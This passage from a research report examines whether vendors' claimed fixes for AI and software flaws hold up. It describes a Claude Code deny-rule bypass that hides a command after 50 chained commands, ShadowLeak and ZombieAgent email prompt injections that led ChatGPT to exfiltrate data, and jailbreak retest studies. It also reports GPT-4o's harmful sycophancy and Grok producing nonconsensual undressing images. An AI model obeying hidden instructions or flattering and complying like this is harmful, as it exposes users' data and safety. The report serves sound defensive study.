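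CNAs and the NVD often give the same record different scores. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared their scores in records up to January 2025. Of the 43,997 records that both had scored, 26,931 (61%) had different scores.

The researchers also asked the NVD, six CNAs and other experts for explanations. Some cited mistakes and vague descriptions. Others said a company may know about protections that outsiders can't see, or that one flaw can allow both an easy attack and a harder, more damaging one. NVD analysts said they may have to assume the worst when a description leaves something out.

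People who have carried out an attack can disagree with its published scores. Two analysts who had exploited a well-known flaw in runC, a program for running isolated software, judged that the attacker needed high privileges. The NVD and two Linux companies had scored the flaw as requiring no privileges, and a third company had scored it as requiring low privileges.

Scores seem to have become more consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that before 2025, 48% of CNAs had a typical record that differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight choices. Between February 2025 and March 2026, 16% did. Descriptions also became longer, which may have helped. But both percentages count a missing NVD score as agreement, so part of the improvement could come from the NVD scoring fewer records.

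A company has a motive to score its own flaws low. Zhang and colleagues' model puts a typical software maker's score slightly below the NVD's when the two disagree. They report that software makers tended to score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD, but that figure compares software makers with other kinds of CNA and has to be added to the model's starting value of about −1.5. A finder has the opposite motive, since a severe flaw brings a larger bounty and more attention. The assumptions behind two scores are therefore more informative than the gap between them, as with the 1.8 for the empty-list sandbox flaw.

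### Descriptions and fixed versions: the deny-rule flaw

Two descriptions of a flaw can differ without either being wrong. *Generating Informative CVE Description From ExploitDB Posts by Extractive Summarization* (2021) cites CVE-2016-2226, which is described as an integer overflow in the CVE record and as a buffer overflow in a published exploit. An integer overflow can lead to a buffer overflow, so one description may name the cause and the other the result. It is unclear whether the company and the finder of a flaw in Claude Code's deny rules were describing the same thing.

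Claude Code users can set deny rules to block particular commands, such as the data-transfer tool `curl`. The security firm Adversa AI studied source code that Anthropic had accidentally published at the end of March 2026 and found that Claude Code would individually check at most 50 commands joined together. If there were more than 50, it skipped the deny rules and asked the user for permission. An attacker could put a long list of build steps in a project's instruction file and hide a harmful command at position 51.

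Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) demonstrates this with two tests. In the first, Claude Code refused to run a single `curl` command. In the second, `curl` came after 50 `true` commands, which do nothing, and Claude Code displayed a prompt warning that there were "too many to safety-check individually" and offering to proceed.

The demonstration is convincing, but Adversa's description goes further than its tests. Adversa calls the bypass silent and says no warning appeared, but its second test produced a prompt that explained the problem, though without telling the user that a deny rule applied. Adversa adds that automated systems approve such prompts with nobody watching, which would be much worse, but neither test covered that case. It also blames the bypass on the cost of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for a model's work, but the internal Anthropic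 ticket it cites was about a frozen screen, and Adversa describes checking deny rules as "cheap string matching". It rates the severity as "Critical" in the article's title but "High" in the table of details.

On 4 April Adversa AI added that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90 and had "politely called" it "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". That phrase is in the changelog, but at the end of a line that begins "Hardened PowerShell tool permission checks". Adversa had found the flaw in the code for Bash, the command system that Claude Code normally uses on Mac and Linux. PowerShell is a different command system, used mainly on Windows, and Claude Code's separate tool for it had been available for only a week, as a preview.

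The wording doesn't fit well either. "Parse-fail" suggests that Claude Code couldn't interpret a command, but in Adversa's test it correctly split the command into 51 parts, then stopped because there were too many.

Anthropic announced more fixes to Bash permissions in version 2.1.98, on 9 April. One addressed the same symptom, deny rules "being downgraded to a prompt", but the cause was a command that changed folders partway through. None of the entries for these releases mentions a limit of 50. Anthropic may have fixed the flaw Adversa reported in 2.1.90 without listing it, or in a different version. The changelog doesn't show which, so a security team that treats 2.1.90 as the fixed version is relying on Adversa's guess. Repeating Adversa's second test on 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 would show whether the guess was right.

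### Dates

Version 2.1.90 was released on 1 April 2026, according to both Anthropic's changelog and npm, and Claude Code Digest (2026) was describing it by 04:48 on 2 April. A news site, Claw Times, dates Anthropic's fix for the deny-rule flaw to 6 April, crediting another site, Let's Data Science, for the date. That can't be the release date of 2.1.90. The changelog lists no release on 6 April, since version 2.1.92 came out on 4 April and the next one listed, 2.1.94, on 7 April.

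A record may give the date someone wrote about a fix instead of the date it was released. Matins (2026), a news digest, made this kind of mistake with version 2.1.114, which Anthropic released on 18 April. The digest dated the release 19 April in that day's issue and 21 April in a later one.

Databases contain similar errors. For CVE-2026-25723, vuln.today lists "Patch released Mar 31, 2026", but Anthropic had released the fixed version, 2.0.55, on 26 November 2025. Cybersecurity Help gives 30 April as the publication date, almost three months after the CVE record appeared. A researcher who took the patch date from vuln.today would conclude that Anthropic left users without a fix for 53 days after publishing the flaw, although the fix came 72 days before publication. Errors of a few days matter less to users, but they can reverse the recorded order of a fix and its announcement.

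### How errors spread

Databases copied the description of CVE-2026-25723 from one another, as they did with CVE-2025-58764, so a mistake in the original would have reached all of them. For example, OSV imported its entry from a file in GitHub's advisory database. Copies differ mainly in what each database adds, such as a score or a date, and those additions can be wrong even if the original is right.

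News sites also build on one another's mistakes. Claw Times used the false date of 6 April to work out a "specific risk window" and told readers to worry particularly about projects they had copied between 1 and 6 April. The window's start and end dates are both wrong, because the flaw existed before Adversa revealed it and a user's exposure depended on the version of Claude Code they were running, regardless of when they copied the project. Claw Times also wrote that the harmful command would run "without warning", which repeats Adversa's overstatement, and that a fix had existed "for months", which Adversa's article doesn't claim.

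Articles written by AI aren't necessarily worse. The Slop, which calls itself an AI newsroom, correctly explains in *Built to say no until you ask enough times* that Claude Code asked the user for permission. It also keeps Adversa's caution, writing that the problem "appears to have been addressed" in version 2.1.90. But it doesn't mention that the changelog line is about PowerShell, so a reader who found the same version number in both articles would still have only Adversa's account of the fix.

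Even the version number can be wrong. AI Tools Aggregator's *Claude Code v2.1.93 Released* (2026) announced a release that Anthropic's changelog doesn't list, and credited it with features that Anthropic had introduced in 2.1.89. Anyone who used the article to check whether their installation was up to date would have been looking for a version that may never have existed.

Incident trackers can carry such mistakes into their statistics. The OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* is an entry in its AI incident monitor, with a summary and classification that AI generated from a news article. It credits Aonan Guan with finding both sandbox flaws, gives them a single duration of over five months, and states that Anthropic published no advisories. But another user first reported the empty-list flaw, which lasted 37 days, and Anthropic published an advisory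 for the library that contained it.

The monitor also distinguishes incidents from hazards. It classified the sandbox flaws as an incident even though its own entry reported no confirmed attack, so a researcher who counted its incidents as cases of actual harm would include this one. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns against treating it as the organisation's official view, but someone who downloads only the totals could easily miss those warnings.

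### Who has to correct a record?

The CVE Program's rules are stricter about consistency than about accuracy. Under clause 4.5.2.3, the advisories of a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must generally support its CVE records and must not contradict them. A company that put the same wrong version number in both would comply with the clause.

The duties to correct errors, in clause 4.5.3, are weaker:

| Clause | What it provides |
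|---|---|
| 4.5.3.1 | A CNA should update a record when important information changes, for example when a fix becomes available |
| 4.5.3.2 | A CNA should correct materially wrong information |
| 4.5.3.3 | A CNA may make other updates, and should weigh their cost and value and the age of the record |
| 4.5.3.4 | In urgent cases, an organisation at the top of the CVE hierarchy may ask the programme's secretariat to make a critical correction that the CNA hasn't made |

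Anyone can also dispute the content of a record, through the same procedure as for a refusal to assign a number.

The consistency rule is also limited because a CVE record doesn't have to include a severity score. If it has none, a company could publish two conflicting scores without contradicting the record. *An Empirical Study of Android Security Bulletins in Different Vendors* (2020) found that Samsung had rated the same flaw high in November 2016 and moderate in July 2018. Samsung had also listed another flaw as not applicable to its devices, then included it in a later bulletin.

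None of these clauses would have required Anthropic to clarify the changelog line about deny rules, because the rules on corrections cover CVE records and no known CVE record describes Adversa's flaw. These rules also don't bind news sites or databases that only copy records. GitLab and OSV invite readers to suggest corrections, and the NVD accepted all 16 corrections that Qi and colleagues suggested. But a correction in one database reaches the others only when they update their copies.

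## Can a company's statement that unsafe behaviour is fixed be trusted?

When a company says it has fixed unsafe behaviour, readers can mostly trust that it changed something, but not that the failure no longer happens. In the four main cases below, the company did make a change, and there is some evidence that each change helped. But people who retested the products usually found that the failure was still there, sometimes in another part of the product or in a slightly different form. Outsiders often have only the company's word for a behavioural fix, because they can rarely install it and test it themselves, as they can with a software version named in an advisory.

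### Why behavioural fixes leave so little evidence

A behavioural fix almost never gets a CVE ID, because companies such as OpenAI exclude unsafe model behaviour from their CVE policies. It may not get a new version name either. OpenAI made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and called every version GPT-4o. OpenAI announced some model changes by email but made others without telling users, which is partly why Liu, Cong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from January 2024 for *Robustness Over Time* (2026).

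As with other server-side fixes, the old version is usually unavailable afterwards. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026, so nobody can now repeat a test of its behaviour there.

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, because the software picks each word partly at random. The same prompt can produce 49 safe answers and then an unsafe one. Engineers can often repair a faulty permission check completely, but retraining a model usually just makes some answers less likely. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had cut ChatGPT's poor responses to people in distress by 65–80%. That is a large improvement, but describing the problem as "fixed" would hide the 20–35% of poor responses that remained.

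### What companies do publish

| Record | What it usually contains | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Model release notes | A date and a few sentences about the change | How often the failure happened before and after |
| System card (a safety report that accompanies a new model) | Test scores for the new model and its predecessor | The test prompts, and scores for the smaller updates in between |
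| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) | The exact wording of the instructions | Changes to the model itself or to its filters |
| Postmortem | A dated account of what went wrong and how the company responded | Measurements, and any failure that the public didn't notice |

Release notes are often too short to be useful. In its *Model Release Notes* for 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini because monitoring tools had detected "an increase in content flags". It didn't say what kind of content had been flagged or how large the increase was. OpenAI had released that version less than a week earlier, but the notes have no entry for the release, so people who relied on them learned of it only when OpenAI reversed it.

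System cards contain more numbers, but it can be hard to find out whether the problems they report were later fixed. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the faster GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech. It had also become worse at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI promised to follow up on both problems, but its release notes up to May 2026 don't report a fix for either. OpenAI may well have made the improvements in a later model without listing them, but readers can't tell from the notes whether it did.

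OpenAI's October 2025 report on people in distress is a better example for such records to follow. The report, an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, compares two dated versions of the same model, from 15 August and 3 October. The 3 October release note described the same update without the 65–80% figure.

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, still found the company's evidence inadequate. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he objected that OpenAI had published the share of users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or psychosis without any earlier figures for comparison. Georgetown Law (2025) adds that OpenAI did not explain its method in detail and that the company warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". These objections concern the number of users in trouble, while the 65–80% figure is about the quality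 of the model's answers, which could improve without that number changing much.

Outsiders can sometimes compare two versions of a system prompt word by word. Fortune (2025) describes one such comparison from April 2025, when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it less flattering. The comparison shows what the company wanted the model to do, but not whether the model did it. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that system prompts have "a more limited impact" on a model's outputs than further training.

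### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

That change was part of the best-documented behavioural fix so far. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could harm them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, ChatGPT praised someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. In another, it began insisting after an hour of conversation that the user was a divine messenger.

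OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI announced that people were now using "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". In a longer postmortem on 2 May, it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its automated tests and a small user trial looked good. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

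OpenAI's postmortem is unusually frank, and there is little reason to doubt that the company restored the old version. Its claim that the old version was "more balanced" is harder to check, because OpenAI published no sycophancy score for either version.

A retest supported the claim. After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). It replied that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity" in the literal sense. This is the right answer, but it came in response to one direct question, whereas the user who was called a divine messenger had been talking to ChatGPT for an hour.

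Adler, writing as sjadler (2025), didn't think the matter was settled. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he asked what sycophancy tests would have shown even if OpenAI had run them. In the later New York Times essay, he estimated that such tests cost less than $10 in computing power. At that cost, OpenAI could easily have published results with its first statement.

It published some three months later, in the GPT-5 card:

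| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Latest version of GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, faster model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early trials with real users, the faster GPT-5 model also gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This GPT-4o was the version left after the April fix, and by OpenAI's own measure it was still nearly three times as sycophantic as its successor. That doesn't contradict what OpenAI said in April, when it promised only an improvement on the withdrawn version. But the card has no score for the withdrawn version, so outsiders can't work out how much of the problem the rollback removed.

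The new scores may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 by rewarding it for low sycophancy scores. If the evaluation used the same scoring method, part of the gain could come from GPT-5 learning which responses get low scores. The results from real users are better evidence, though they also depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy.

OpenAI also admitted that its release notes "didn't have enough information" and promised to announce even subtle updates in future, with known limitations. The o4-mini version that was missing from the notes came out about four weeks later. Soon after GPT-5's release, OpenAI made that model "warmer and friendlier" and said that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy", according to a post that a user quotes in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The post gave no figures, and the model release notes have no entry for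 this change either.

### How many clean retests are enough?

CNN's single question would have been a good test if the flattering model had failed nearly every time. Detecting rarer failures takes many more attempts. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a chatbot still gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time. A tester who tries 100 times has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs 299 attempts.

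| True failure rate | Chance that 100 attempts are all clean | Clean attempts needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

If a tester sees no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. After 300 attempts, that limit is about 1%.

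Even 300 attempts without a failure may not be reassuring for a popular product. OpenAI said in spring 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week and the model failed in one conversation out of 100,000, there would be 5,000 failures a week, but 300 attempts would have only a 0.3% chance of finding one.

The formula also holds only if the attempts resemble real use. A hundred rewordings of one question provide much less information than a hundred different conversations, because the model may handle all the rewordings the same way. A single failure shows that a fix is incomplete, but not that it had no effect.

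### X's statement about Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users generated at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

On 14 January 2026 the company announced on X that technical changes now stopped "the Grok account" from letting users edit pictures of real people in bikinis and other revealing clothing, and that this applied to all users, including those who paid. Bloomberg reported the announcement under a much broader headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The company's sentence covers "the Grok account", which posts publicly on X, and doesn't mention private chats with Grok or Grok's separate app and website.

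A reporter at The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so in its app, in the chat window on X and on its website, which didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

Reuters (2026) ran a larger test with nine of its reporters. According to dev.ua, the six men and three women uploaded photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%, between 14 and 16 January. In 31 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used for humiliation. At that rate of compliance, two attempts would be enough to reveal the failure 97% of the time.

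The series began on the day of the announcement, so the new measures may not have reached every user when the reporters made their first attempts. But Reuters described the problem as continuing when it published its results on 3 February.

Reuters also found that part of the fix had worked. Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood of sexualized imagery", according to the Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. X's statement was therefore roughly accurate about the public account, the one place it named. This matters to victims because images on a public account spread furthest, but someone who had read only the headline would have expected private requests to fail too.

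xAI's fullest reply came in a Dutch court, where Offlimits, an organisation that works against online sexual abuse, had sued. Its lawyers argued that a "100% guarantee" was impossible because malicious users keep finding ways around security measures, according to IO+. This is true of any filter, but it is a poor answer to the Reuters test, because the reporters used no tricks and told Grok that the subjects didn't consent.

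DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that Offlimits did its own retest shortly before the trial and managed to make a video of digitally undressed people, and that the judge concluded xAI's measures were insufficient. The Amsterdam court banned the function on 26 March 2026. DutchNews.nl describes the penalty as €100,000 for each infringement, while the European Audiovisual Observatory, citing the judgment, gives it as €100,000 a day. Both give a limit of €10 million. The court also ordered X and xAI to confirm to Offlimits in writing how they had complied. Such a letter could be a much better record than a post on X, but as the Observatory describes the order, the companies don't have to publish the letter.

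In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. This is weaker evidence about the fix, because users may have made some of those images before January, and a company can stop a model from making new images without deleting the old ones. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, was still publishing updates on its own Grok investigation in October.

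### Waymo and the school buses

Outsiders had to look for the failure in Grok, but the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded a failure by Waymo's driverless taxis during ordinary school days. The taxis were illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and Waymo tried to correct this by changing their driving software.

The timeline comes from a letter from Austin's school district (Austin ISD), Community Impact (2025), Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the NTSB (which investigates transport accidents in the US), and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

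| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opens an investigation |
| 5 November | Waymo assures the district by letter that software updates are in place to resolve the problem |
| 17 November | Waymo notifies the district that it has fixed the problem |
| Late November | The district has counted 19 violations, 5 of them since the letter of 5 November, and asks Waymo to stop driving at school travel times |
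| 1 December | A Waymo car receives its 20th citation of the school year |
| 5 December | Waymo announces a software recall, calls its recent fixes sufficient and declines to suspend service |
| 10 December | Waymo notifies the regulator of the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more incidents occur |
| Mid-January | The district's count reaches 24 |

Ten of the 24 violations came after Waymo's first assurance, and at least five came after its second. In one of the ten, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

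By January, Waymo was making a more modest claim. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* quotes a spokesperson who had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update". The spokesperson also pointed out that Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That may be a good argument for driverless cars in general, but it doesn't address the district's concern about school buses.

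The district's count is compatible with an improvement. The cars committed five violations in the few weeks between Waymo's first letter and the district's reply, and five from 1 December to mid-January, a longer period that included the winter holidays. Neither side seems to have published how many stopped buses the cars encountered, so nobody else can calculate a failure rate. Five violations would be 1% of 500 encounters but 0.1% of 5,000. Waymo is in a good position to count the encounters and could support its claim by publishing the number.

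After the district's letter, the regulator, NHTSA, had to ask Waymo whether it had developed an appropriate fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed the company with these questions.

### Radware breaks a repaired defence

A retest that confirms a fix can also be falsely reassuring. In June 2025 the security company Radware told OpenAI about an attack it called ShadowLeak. The attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When ChatGPT's Deep Research feature read the mailbox, it followed the instructions and sent private data to the attacker, without the victim clicking on anything. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates Radware's report to 18 June and the repair to early August. The notice is dated 22 September, several weeks after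 the repair.

ShadowLeak depended on ChatGPT building a web address that contained the stolen data and then opening it. OpenAI blocked the attack by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), Creative Collaboration's copy of an article from the technology site Ars Technica. Anyone who repeated the original attack would have found that the fix worked.

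In January 2026 Radware announced a second attack, which got around the restriction with what the article describes as a simple change. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that data theft through ChatGPT was possible again. OpenAI had blocked the specific route by which data left ChatGPT, but hidden text in an email could still influence the model's behaviour. Comment and Control, the attack on coding agents, exposed a similar weakness in Anthropic's decision to block one command.

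Radware sells security products, and it used the announcement to advertise a webinar. But it also reports that it disclosed the new flaw to OpenAI and acknowledges that the attack builds on its earlier one.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for publishing few details about repairs of this kind. It explained in the GPT-5 card that it had not described all its defences against hidden instructions, because attackers would adapt to them. Without those details, though, customers can't judge whether a repair covers a whole class of attacks or only the one that somebody reported.

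### How long do fixes for jailbreaks hold?

No study seems to have measured how long a jailbreak fix typically lasts. The closest evidence is about filters that detect jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, 2025) used real conversations from a ten-month period and found that a filter trained only once eventually fails, because people change their attacks. The most general jailbreaks changed slowly enough that a filter could keep detecting them if it was continually retrained on new conversations. A company that relies on such a filter has to keep retraining it, so a statement that the filter works is reliable only for a limited time.

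New versions of a model can also undo earlier gains. Liu and colleagues found that one version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it, but was the worst of the three at resisting two other kinds of misleading input. Those models are old, but researchers have found similar reversals in much newer ones:

- *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared two versions of Grok by searching for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. For biological topics, the search found ten in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subject areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor or more.
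- *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker and counted an answer as harmful if at least four of five AI judges agreed. It obtained 620 harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from the later Fable 5.1, although it tried only half as many families of attack on Fable 5.1.

In the Grok retest, the failure did disappear, at least within the limits of that search. If xAI had announced that it had fixed biological jailbreaks, the claim would have held up, but a claim that Grok 4.5 was harder to jailbreak in general would not have.

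The two studies' results for Fable 5 can both be true, although they appear to conflict. *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreaks in it, but a model can resist every universal jailbreak and still give harmful answers to hundreds of prompts written for particular requests. Anthropic and a critic could therefore each truthfully cite a different result.

Some fixes make an attack harder without stopping it. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed more than seven hours to break the second. The speaker calls time a rough measure, but it shows a real improvement that testing only whether a model can be broken would miss.

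*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) found something similar with a new attack, which the researchers tested on leading models in May 2026 and reported to the companies. When they later tried it on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it was much less effective but still worked some of the time. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from their report, since OpenAI had changed the whole model in the meantime.

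### Designing a retest

A tester should first try the original attack, because it is the only one the company has clearly claimed to stop, and then vary it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set an AI agent that repaired software against another that tried to break it again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of them, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the repair and found a way around it. The same rate wouldn't apply to ChatGPT, because the rounds were not independent and people who attack ChatGPT can't read OpenAI's repairs. However, Radware got around one of OpenAI's repairs without seeing any code.

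The tester also has to use the exact model that the company claims to have fixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on twelve models. Only 151 of them (4.7%) worked at least nine times out of ten on every model, and another 215 (6.7%) worked at most one time in ten on every model. Whether the rest worked depended on the model. A prompt may therefore stop working just because the company retrained the model, even if nobody tried to fix that failure. This is another reason to test variations of a prompt before crediting the company with a fix.

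It helps to record whether the model or a filter refused a request. *For Research Purpose Only* tried two older attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's filters rejected the prompts before they reached the model. Those results show that the filters worked, but not how the model would have responded. The distinction matters if a company applies a filter in one place and not in another, as X may have done with Grok's public account.

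The conclusion can also depend on how many attempts a model gets and which versions are compared. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between code that works and code that is also secure across successive AI models. For Google's models, the gap narrowed significantly by the newest generation when each model had 50 attempts at a task, but not when it had one. For three Chinese model families, comparing only the oldest and newest versions would have shown the gap narrowing and missed that it had widened in between.

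Finally, a tester who wants to check a claim of improvement needs results from before the fix, and detecting a small improvement takes a lot of them. A tester needs about 2,300 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the model runs on the company's servers, the tester has to finish the attempts on the old version before the company replaces it. For the flattering version of GPT-4o, that would have left less than a week.

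## How can outsiders check a fix history, and what can they conclude from it?

Outsiders can check a good deal of a company's fix history if they plan ahead, although each method works for only some kinds of fix. They have to save most of the evidence early, because companies withdraw releases, edit pages and replace hosted models. For example, a tester who wants results from before a fix has to start collecting them before anyone announces it.

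### Testing every release

For installed software, the most reliable check is to run one test on every version:

1. Download each release on the day it appears, and note its date and its hash, a short fingerprint of the file.
2. Write a test that reproduces the flaw, and confirm that the attack works on a version everyone agrees is vulnerable.
3. Run the test on each release in turn, on an isolated machine with the same settings.
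4. Record whether the attack worked, failed or could not run.

An attack on an old version may fail only because the program no longer starts. Anthropic, for example, forced users off versions of Claude Code before 1.0.24. An old copy of a coding agent also uses whatever model the company hosts now, so a test that depends on the model's output mixes old code with a new model. Testers can avoid this second problem by sending a fixed command straight to the permission check or the network filter.

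A tester can save time by starting with the middle release and halving the range after each test. Among the 385 versions in Claude Code's changelog, this would find the release with the fix in about nine tests. But the method assumes that the company fixed the flaw once and kept the fix in every later release. If Anthropic added the host-name fix in version 2.1.88 and lost it in 2.1.89, the tester could miss the flaw's return. Only someone who had saved 2.1.88 before Anthropic withdrew it could test all three disputed versions.

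A clean result shows only that one attack no longer works. Others may still succeed, as Radware's second attack on ChatGPT did. Outsiders can't use this method to check server-side fixes because they never had the old version.

### Comparing the code

To test a fix, outsiders need to know what flaw it was meant to repair. If the company hasn't described the flaw, they can look for the repair by comparing two releases. *Patch Wednesday*, from the security vendor Akamai, describes the usual steps. Researchers find the file that probably contained the flaw, compare its two versions, separate the security changes from routine ones and work out the cause. Then they look for a way to trigger the flaw and check whether the repair is complete. Akamai says this can take weeks. The comparison would be harder still for Claude Code, because Anthropic has shipped it as one compressed file of about 13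 megabytes, and compression tools can rename much of the code from one build to the next.

With open-source code, researchers can examine each change separately and use software to look for security fixes. Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, trained 270 models to do this, using datasets of up to 183,000 code changes. When they limited false alarms to 0.5% of ordinary changes, every trained model that saw only the code missed at least 80% of the security fixes.

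Models do much better when they are given the developer's message about the change as well as the code. One of the smaller models, CodeBERT, scored 0.88 with both, 0.86 with the message alone and 0.64 with the code alone, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The message doesn't help much with silent fixes, because the developer has usually left out the words that would reveal the fix. CodeBERT's code-only score fell further, to 0.53, on projects that were not in its training data.

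Language models can also identify security fixes without special training. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested several, including a GPT-4o agent that could request more details about each change. Of the changes the agent flagged, 86.15% were security fixes, and it wrongly flagged 14.4% of ordinary changes.

The 86% figure would not hold in a normal project, where security fixes are much rarer than in the test data. Suppose a project makes 1,000 changes, ten of them security fixes. The models that Loose and colleagues trained would raise about five false alarms and find at most two of the fixes. The GPT-4o agent would raise about 143 false alarms, so even if it found all ten fixes, about 14 in 15 of its alarms would be false.

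Today's best models would probably do better, because GPT-4o is old and the largest model Loose and colleagues trained was an open one with 80 billion parameters. According to Anthropic's dashboard, by November 2026 outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws that Claude models found in open-source software and confirmed 94.2% of them. Finding a flaw is a different task from recognising a repair, but both require understanding what code does. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of whether the newest models can recognise silent fixes.

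People can usually make the final decision about whether a change is a security fix. Two experts who separately judged 200 changes for Loose and colleagues disagreed on only 11. Their judgements also cast doubt on the labels in the training data. Of the changes that earlier researchers had labelled as security fixes but that had no CVE record, only 28.8% repaired something an attacker could plausibly exploit, so a researcher who used those labels to count unrecorded fixes would get far too many.

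### Saving changelogs and policy pages

A company can edit a web page without leaving a trace, so outsiders need their own dated copies of changelogs, advisories and policies. They can save each page every day, strip out the menus and advertisements, and compare the text with the previous copy. They can also have an independent web archive save the page, so that nobody has to trust their copy.

Cursor's response to Mindgard shows why this is worth doing. Cursor reported its fix in a marked update to an old forum post, but it could have rewritten the post instead.

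Some edits change only how findings are counted or dated. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists corrections to the company's published figures on flaws in open-source software. Three totals were lower on 2 November 2026 than on 2 October because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic also replaced the date on which it "reported to tracker" each finding with the date on which it was "discovered or logged", which can be earlier. A researcher who compared response times in copies saved before and after this switch could wrongly conclude that maintainers had become slower.

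Anthropic deserves credit for listing these changes, since most companies leave readers to find them. Saved copies of a page miss any edit that the company makes and reverses between saves, and they don't show why the text changed. Proving that nobody has altered a log takes stronger tools than saved pages.

### Matching changelog lines to advisories

With saved copies of both lists, a researcher can work out which fixes have an advisory and which have only a line in the changelog:

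1. Write down what counts as a safety fix before reading the changelog.
2. Have two people label the lines separately, and publish their disagreements.
3. For each fix, note the version, the affected component and what an attacker could have done.
4. Look for an advisory that names the same fixed version, then check that the component and the cause agree too.
5. Mark each match as certain or possible, and report the two totals separately.

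Matching changelog lines to advisories by version number alone easily produces false matches. Anthropic fixed both the empty-list flaw and the `sed` flaw, CVE-2026-25723, in version 2.0.55 of Claude Code. That version's changelog line about proxy DNS would match the `sed` advisory, though the two are unrelated.

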